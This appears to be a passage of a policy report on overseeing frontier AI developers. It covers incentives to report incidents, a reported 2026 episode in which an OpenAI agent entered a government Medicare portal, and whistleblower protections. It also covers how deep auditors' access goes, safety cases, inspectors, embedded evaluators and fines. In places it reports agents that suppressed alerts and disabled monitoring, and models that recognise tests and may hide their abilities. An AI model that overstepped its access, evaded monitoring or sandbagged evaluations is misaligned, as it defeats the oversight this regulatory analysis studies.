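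Wider reporting would bring in near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't. Near misses are valuable because catastrophes are rare, and regulators who hear only about deaths will have very few cases to learn from. But near misses are the incidents that a company can most easily keep to itself.

### Why a company may stay silent

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the conditions for confession in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, someone who has broken a rule can report it and pay a sanction *r*, or stay silent and pay a fine *F* if the authorities find out, which happens with probability *p*. He reports only if

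*r* < *p* × *F*

Suppose the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%. An offender who stays silent then expects to pay $100,000 on average, so any lower sanction for self-reporting will lead them to report. If the government sets that sanction just below $100,000, the rule deters almost as well as before, because offenders expect to pay nearly the same amount. The government also no longer has to track down offenders who report themselves, and they pay a fixed amount instead of risking a large fine.

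The official sanction may be the smallest part of what an AI developer loses when a problem becomes known. Suppose reporting a problem would cost the company $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, while exposure by someone else would cost it $10 million plus a $1 million fine. If the chance of exposure is 10%, silence costs $1.1 million on average, so the company stays silent even if the regulator waives the fine for reporting. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the regulator would have to raise the chance of exposure above 45% or the fine above $40 million.

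The model also assumes that the offender knows what he did. A developer with billions of agent logs may have to spend heavily to find out. If the penalty for confessing equals the average penalty for staying silent, searching the logs doesn't reduce what the company expects to pay, so it saves money by leaving them unread. A regulator that wants companies to search must either set a lower penalty for confessing or require the search itself.

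Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System with less risk of punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration disciplines pilots, but NASA runs the reporting system and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and a pilot with a recent violation can't use it.

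*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats it as a design choice whether the agency that receives reports should also regulate. Separating the two roles would probably help AI developers talk more freely, but less than it helped pilots. There are thousands of airline pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so an anonymous report about a very capable model would soon be traced to its developer. Even if the regulator waived fines, a developer that reported an incident could still lose customers or face private lawsuits. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests but gives no immunity to the company that files one.

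### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents presented to Australia's parliament, reports that the agent ran inside the company without the safeguards that public models usually have. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

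The breach took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past runs that began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the whole gap from breach to email. OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach for about 55 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew and didn't tell the Australians. If either law had covered the incident, California's 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August and New York's 72-hour limit by 15 August, but neither would have shortened the first 55 days.

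OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised, said that it was better to inform people even with partial information, and agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Delaying publication can be justified, because an announcement may draw attackers to a hole that nobody has fixed. OpenAI's reporting policy of 16 September has a "Slow Track" for incidents that affect third parties. But this reason doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim, who has to fix the hole.

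By contrast, OpenAI could hardly expect the Hugging Face attack to stay hidden, because the victim had already stopped it. The company announced its role on 21 July, the same month as the attack. Disclosure came much sooner than for the incident that others were unlikely to discover, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. Two incidents can't prove the model, especially since the Hugging Face attack was also larger and easier for OpenAI to recognise as urgent.

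The model explains OpenAI's search for further incidents less well. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed more than 100 organisations. Two days of that cost as much as the largest fine for one violation of California's SB 53, so fear of the fine can't have been the motive. The publicity after Hugging Face is a more likely explanation, because a company that expected journalists, investigators or its own staff to uncover the other incidents would want to find them first. OpenAI may also have thought it right to tell the victims. Either way, the search began only after one incident had become public.

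Disclosure then had legal consequences for OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of states wanted OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach until it could show they were safe. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to NPR, and other developers could conclude that candour helps plaintiffs. But California also faults OpenAI for revealing too little, which makes silence riskier too. A court could make the incentive to disclose clearer by reducing penalties for incidents that a company reported promptly.

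The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. California has set up a dedicated portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers to developers and the public, but its law requires a report only to the state, not to the victim.

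### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell a regulator about incidents that managers decided not to report, and about the argument that preceded the decision. This raises the chance of detection, which in Kaplow and Shavell's model makes the company more likely to report itself.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly and report to directors quarterly. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear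 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The weakness is that the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the data centre running might be the first to see an agent where it shouldn't be, but she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Contractors and former employees are also excluded, though Newsom's panel wants to include them. New York's final law dropped its whistleblower protections altogether, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

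Employees with a legal right to speak can still have reasons to stay silent. Many own shares that would lose value in a scandal, and people in a small industry remember who caused trouble. Employees can also be wrong or hold grudges, and most see only part of the company, so an agency should treat a tip as a reason to ask for documents, not as a finding.

### Testing at different depths of access

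Officials who test the model themselves don't have to rely on anyone's account of it. What they learn depends on how much access they have. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending questions to a model and reading the answers is not enough for a serious audit.

| Access | What the tester can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
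| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible words | Most of what happens inside the model |
| White-box | Read the weights and internal activity, and train the model further | How the developer built it and what its own tests found |
| Outside-the-box | Read training records, data and internal test results | Whatever the company did not record |

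When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a black-box tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill, has learned to refuse, or sits behind a filter that blocks the question. If someone steals the weights, a model that has the skill is much more dangerous than one that lacks it, because the thief gets the model without the filter and can train away the refusals. A white-box tester can try the same retraining and see what the model does afterwards.

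Developers have good reasons to limit access, since every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. They also benefit when a shallow test finds little. An agency can address the security concern by testing on the developer's own machines, so that the weights stay there. Even with full access, though, an agency can't recover missing records. According to the Associated Press's description of the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

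### Models that recognise a test

Deep access has become more important because models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by having models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models did better on agent tasks than on chats. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

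The study asked models directly, which doesn't show how often they notice unprompted that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked that it might be under evaluation in about 13% of transcripts from an automated set of tests. It may have noticed in other cases without saying so. In an experiment that requires white-box access, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this recognition, and misbehaviour rose in some tests.

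Recognition matters for approval if it leads a dangerous model to behave well during the test. In the licensing section's example, a test caught 80% of dangerous models and had to catch about 56% to be worth using. If dangerous models recognise the test and hide their abilities in a share *w* of cases, the test catches only 0.8 × (1 − *w*) of them. At *w* = 30%, the catch rate falls to 56% and a pass barely justifies approval. If *w* is any higher, the agency should refuse every model. Nobody has measured *w* for a real model, and the 13% above is not an estimate of it, since a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

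To catch a model that hides its abilities when it recognises a test, an agency needs tests that look like ordinary work, records of behaviour in actual use, or white-box methods that show whether recognising the test changed the result. Raising the pass mark would fail more safe models without catching the one that hides its abilities, which passes at any mark.

### Making the developer argue its case

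*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a test score, a safety case explains why the system is safe. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its safety framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

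In the paper's illustrative sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to do this. Suppose one claim in such a case is that the model cannot carry out a cyberattack on a hospital network without expert help. The argument is that an attacker must complete a long series of steps, that the model failed to complete them on practice networks, and that real hospitals are no easier to attack. The evidence is 200 failed attempts and reports from outside red-teamers.

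A reviewer could start by working out what 200 failed attempts rule out. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would allow up to about 150 successful attacks if users tried 10,000 times. She could then ask whether the practice networks resemble real hospitals, and whether the testers ran only one agent at a time, since hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. She could also have the model trained further on hacking and repeat the test, or look for signs that it had recognised the practice network as a test.

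She should also check which use the case covers. A safety case for a public product with its filters switched on would not cover the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because that agent ran internally without the usual safeguards. The case also expires: Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools and for a limited amount of extra training, after which the developer must write a new one.

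After the summer of 2026, few reviewers would accept the hospital claim for the most capable models. Developers would have to argue instead that their safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show either reliably for much more dangerous systems. Critics have warned that safety cases in older industries create false assurance, because the company writes the document, chooses the evidence and wants a particular answer. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they prevent accidents. A safety case gives a regulator specific claims to challenge, which is useful only if the agency employs people who know how to challenge them.

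## Expertise, staffing and inspectors on site

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law gives an agency the records of a million agent runs, and in 100 of them an agent broke into a system it was supposed to leave alone. Six inspectors who each read one record every five minutes get through 2,880 in a 40-hour week. If they pick records at random, they have a 25% chance of finding at least one break-in. If they write a filter that flags 2,000 suspicious runs, including 80 of the 100 break-ins, they can read every flagged record within the week. The agency has the same data in both cases, but it needs people with the right skills to write the filter and work out what it misses.

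After the Hugging Face attack, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, went to OpenAI to investigate with a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

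### What an inspector has to be able to do

An inspector of AI developers needs to know how to design a test and how tests go wrong, for example when a model recognises that it is being tested. Some of the work is machine learning, such as retraining a model to see whether it can do a task it refuses to do. Some is computer security, because someone has to check whether a sandbox is isolated and whether a thief could copy the weights. Some is ordinary investigation, which means rebuilding a sequence of events from logs, interviewing staff, and noticing when two accounts don't match. Few people can do all of this, so an agency needs teams with a mix of skills.

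An AI safety regulator can't recruit people trained in an established method, the way a tax office recruits accountants. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. The regulator therefore needs researchers who can invent methods, and developers want to hire the same people.

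Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They still think regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules, and they urge governments to build up regulatory capacity quickly. An agency that judges practices can perhaps manage with a small staff, but only if its staff are highly skilled.

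### Hiring experts at government pay

The three best-known public bodies in the field are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office. The figures below date from 2025 and early 2026 and may have risen since.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff |
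| US CAISI | A few dozen | Up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 | Ordinary federal ceiling of about $197,000 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff | Part of the European Commission's budget | Commission scales, from roughly €4,000 a month for graduates on contract |

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. The stock alone is worth more than seven times the top technical salary in London. CAISI's $10 million would cover fewer than seven awards of that size.

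Britain has narrowed the pay gap with AI developers through a special pay rule. More than half of the top pay package at the UK institute is an allowance for technical talent, added to a normal civil service salary. Congress similarly exempted US bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale. Neither rule comes close to matching a developer's offer, but some people will accept less money for public work. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

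A government could also use experts it already pays. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess frontier models for the government. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Adding an assessor would make each review longer. The centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity, but they may not have enough people who understand how companies train frontier models.

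Hiring experts compromises a regulator's independence the least, since the public pays them and a developer can't dismiss them. Some may still hope for a job at a developer, which a later section discusses. A more immediate weakness of the British and American bodies is that neither has a general legal power to demand a model, so even a well-paid expert there depends on the developer's cooperation.

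### Delegating the work to the company

An agency that can't hire enough experts can use those employed by the companies it regulates. American law has long let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. They are paid by the manufacturer and work in its offices, but they act for the government when they approve a document. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees were part of this arrangement, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people.

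The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. It played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in the design, and important FAA staff had not learned of the change.

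The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Several of the FAA's delegates at Boeing knew about this, but none of them told the FAA. The report also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegates who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

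Even so, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more say over which employees could act for it and penalised companies for interfering with them. An expert panel set up under that law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that retaliation was still possible.

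Regulators would be even more tempted to delegate in AI, where the knowledge gap is wider and the agencies are smaller. A law could let a developer's own safety staff certify its models on the government's behalf, but this would give up more independence than any other way of obtaining expertise. Boeing's delegates mostly checked designs against detailed standards that the FAA had developed over decades, so the FAA could in principle repeat their work. AI has no such standards yet, so a developer's delegates would have to make judgment calls while their employer waited to launch. An agency that had never done the work itself could hardly tell whether those calls were sound or just convenient for the developer.

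### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each operating site, so it can observe the company closely without using the company's employees. These resident inspectors usually begin the day in the control room, reading the operators' logs and asking the crew what has changed. They attend the plant's morning meeting, walk through the buildings, watch tests and repairs, and follow up problems that workers have recorded. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection.

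Federal regulations require the plant to give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. The operator must also provide free office space and may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC chooses and pays the inspectors. It normally limits them to seven years at a site, because inspectors who work at a plant for long enough may start to see problems the way its staff do (see the section on capture). However, each departing inspector takes away years of knowledge about the plant.

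Inspectors on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a lining about a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. The damage had grown over several years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's own review found that both the company and the agency failed to connect the warning signs, including rust that repeatedly clogged filters.

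For an AI inspector, the equivalent of access to the control room would be an account on the developer's internal systems, with permission to read the logs, the monitoring alerts and employees' messages about them. Walking around the office would reveal little, because the work happens in software that may run in data centres hundreds of miles away. The NRC's legal arrangements transfer more easily, since an AI agency could choose its inspectors, rotate them and forbid the company to announce their visits in much the same way.

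### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, and many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

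Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer they have other significant business with. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has an interest in preserving the partnership.

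METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Since October, six of its employees have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have weaker terms, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

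Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access and compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs called the access a real step forward, but objected that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier developer (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

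An earlier project shows how much redaction can matter. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

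METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that an invited evaluator can still disagree publicly with its host. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which is what Cotra warned against.

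On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this sounded like contract work. He praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

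Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot's terms differ sharply from those for METR at Anthropic and for the NRC's inspectors.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The NRC | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person |
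| Access | The same as plant employees, by law | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and records for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports, apart from sensitive security material | METR publishes, with narrow redactions | Transluce publishes, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| Power over the company | The NRC can order a plant to shut down | None | None |

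The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit because it covers the kind of model behind the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also take disputes. Transluce has also promised to report which requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo's rules limit what it can learn from OpenAI's employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager would probably stay away. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards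 for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December, and a fuller assessment was planned for 2027.

No government appointed these evaluators, so none can keep them in place. A company that declined to renew an agreement after a damaging report would be embarrassed but would not break any licensing condition, so an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to be tactful. A law could remove that pressure by having an agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all frontier developers. The six METR employees could then do much the same daily work, reading the same logs, but Anthropic could not remove them. California's proposals for on-site verifiers, covered later, go part of the way toward this arrangement.

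## Inspections and penalties

METR's staff at Anthropic can read the company's logs, but they can't penalise it for what they find. A public inspector can usually penalise a developer, or can pass the evidence to a prosecutor. No agency can watch everything a developer does, so penalties also have to deter violations that an inspector will probably never see.

### How large a fine has to be

Gary Becker, an American economist, worked out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) by assuming that offenders weigh costs and benefits as other people do. Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, and with probability *p* the authorities catch it and impose a fine *F*. Breaking the rule then earns it *G* − *p* × *F* on average, compared with nothing for obeying. The company obeys if

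*p* × *F* > *G*

A government can deter the same violation with a large fine and few inspectors, or with a smaller fine and many. The first is cheaper because it requires fewer salaries, but it stops working once the fine exceeds what the company can pay. Judges may also hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for a minor breach.

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If a company of that size skipped a test required by law or its own safety framework and released a model ten days earlier as a result, it would gain about $129 million in revenue, assuming a tenth of its revenue depended on the new model.

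The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Illinois passed a frontier AI law in July 2026, and the National Law Review puts its maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would allow penalties of $1 million for each day a violation continues.

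| Law | Largest penalty in this example | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About $1.4 billion | About 9% |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, ten days | $10 million | Even certainty is not enough |

Even if Illinois were certain to catch a first offender, the fine would be less than 1% of what the company had gained. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be about 8%. The European threshold is the same for large companies of any size because the gain and the fine both grow with revenue, whereas a fixed fine deters a company less as it grows. In the example, skipping the test earns the company one day's revenue, and the largest European fine takes eleven days' revenue.

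The $129 million is a rough estimate of the gain. It doesn't subtract the cost of earning the revenue, and it assumes that customers who have to wait for the new model spend nothing in the meantime. If the true gain is only a fifth of that, about $26 million, the European fine deters at a 2% chance of punishment, but the American fines still can't. The gain could also be larger, since the first company to release a better model may win customers who stay for years. The example also leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and the staff's wish to prevent harm, which may well lead a developer to obey a rule even when the fine is trivial.

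The European fine is also weaker than it looks. The Act bases the 3% on turnover in the preceding financial year, so the maximum lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. If revenue has grown fivefold since then, the maximum drops to about $280 million and the chance of punishment needed to deter the company rises to 46%. Even after detecting a violation, the European Commission must prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it may then choose a fine well below the maximum. If detection and proof each have a 50% chance and the fine is a third of the maximum, the company expects to pay about 8% of the maximum, slightly too little to deter it.

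A suspension takes away the time on the market that the company gained by cheating. In the example, suspending the new model worldwide for 60 days costs the company six times its gain, so the threat deters cheating if the chance of punishment is above one in six. A suspension in one region is a much weaker deterrent. If Europe brings in a fifth of the revenue, a 60-day suspension there costs only 1.2 times the gain, so the chance of punishment would have to be above five in six.

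The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The fine for ignoring the order would be up to $10 million a day, less than the $12.9 million a day the new model earns in the example. But a court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years, a penalty that executives can't pass on to shareholders as they can a fine.

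### Watching past offenders more closely

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most American factories obeyed pollution rules although regulators seldom inspected them and rarely fined the violators they caught. He modelled a regulator that rarely inspects companies in good standing and often inspects those on a watch list. A company goes on the list if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and it can return to good standing if a later inspection finds it obeying them.

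Suppose that in each period the agency inspects 10% of the companies in good standing and 50% of those on the list, and fines only companies on the list, by $10 million. A company that always cheats ends up on the list permanently and pays an average of $5 million per period. By obeying while on the list, it can return to good standing, where inspections are rarer. If it cheats only while in good standing, it spends a sixth of its time on the list. Obeying there therefore costs it an average of *G*/6 per period over many years, where *G* is its gain from cheating for one period. This is less than the $5 million in fines if *G* is below $30 million. Becker's condition would put the limit at $5 million, because it doesn't count the benefit of returning to good standing.

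If the agency spread the same number of inspections evenly, it would visit one company in six and deter only those that gain less than $1.7 million by breaking the rules. The drawback of Harrington's scheme is that companies obey only a sixth of the time. The agency could keep them on the list longer by requiring an average of five clean inspections instead of one. They would then obey half the time, but only companies that gain less than $10 million would cooperate.

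Current American fines are too small even under this scheme. If Illinois checked one in ten releases by developers in good standing and every release by past offenders, its $3 million fine would influence only companies that gain up to $33 million from a violation. That is about a quarter of the gain from the skipped test. The scheme also tolerates violations by companies in good standing. A regulator can perhaps accept that when a violation causes some extra smoke, but not when a single AI release could cause a disaster.

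An AI agency could use the watch list itself as the penalty. If every release by a past offender had to wait 30 days for a review, each wait would cost the company in the example about $387 million. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected loss from four such waits is $155 million, which exceeds the $129 million gain even without a fine.

### Starting with a warning

Whereas Harrington's regulator changes how often it inspects, the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed changing how severely the regulator responds. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes a pyramid of sanctions, with persuasion at the bottom. If the company doesn't improve, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal charges, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. The regulator moves back down once the company reforms.

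They recommended this because a regulator facing a violation usually can't tell why it happened. Some companies are disorganised or misunderstand the rule, and others cheat because it pays. A regulator that punishes every violation immediately antagonises the first kind, which may then share less information and do only what the law strictly requires. One that only persuades lets the second kind keep cheating. Starting with persuasion lets the regulator see how the company responds before deciding what to do next. Severe sanctions, even if hardly ever used, give companies a reason to take a warning letter seriously.

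Intermediate sanctions also matter. If an agency can only send a letter or close the company, the company can ignore the letter because it knows closure is unlikely. The Illinois law has the opposite problem, since its fines are capped at $3 million per violation. With Claude Fable 5, the US government went almost straight to its most severe sanction, although milder measures might have dealt with a jailbreak.

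Escalating sanctions step by step takes time, which is a serious weakness when regulating AI. A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights has done irreversible harm before the regulator can send its first warning. It would make sense to start with persuasion for a late report or a badly written framework, but with a suspension for any violation that can't be undone.

### Two experiments with inspections

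It is hard to measure whether inspections change what companies do. Inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, so the workplaces they visit look more dangerous than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone inspects.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have chosen but didn't. They counted injuries from workers' compensation records instead of the firms' own logs, because firms often keep better logs after an inspection, which makes injuries appear to rise.

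The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison group, and the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that each inspection was worth very roughly $230,000 to society over that time. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or drove firms out of business. Their estimate of the effect on sales was imprecise, compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

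*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator. The regulator doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of these plants, from about two to four a year according to preliminary figures from 3ie (2019), an organisation that evaluates development programmes. Recently retired officials made the extra visits. In the preliminary results, the regulator cited these plants for violations and threatened them with closure more often, but their compliance with pollution standards rose only slightly.

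Duflo and colleagues think that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. The researchers used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's behaviour, and calculated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

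Random selection can't fully explain why the two studies differ, because the Californian inspections were random too. One likely reason is that the Californian study compared firms that had a random inspection with firms that didn't, while the extra visits in Gujarat were added to a programme that already concentrated on the worst plants. Another is that the Californian employers had more to gain from obeying. An employer that repairs a dangerous machine saves on insurance and lost work. Levine put the savings to employers and their insurers at $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection, so an inspector who points out a hazard may simply be giving good advice. A factory that cleans its smoke pays for the equipment, while its neighbours get most of the benefit. In Becker's terms, *G* is small or even negative for the employer and large for the factory.

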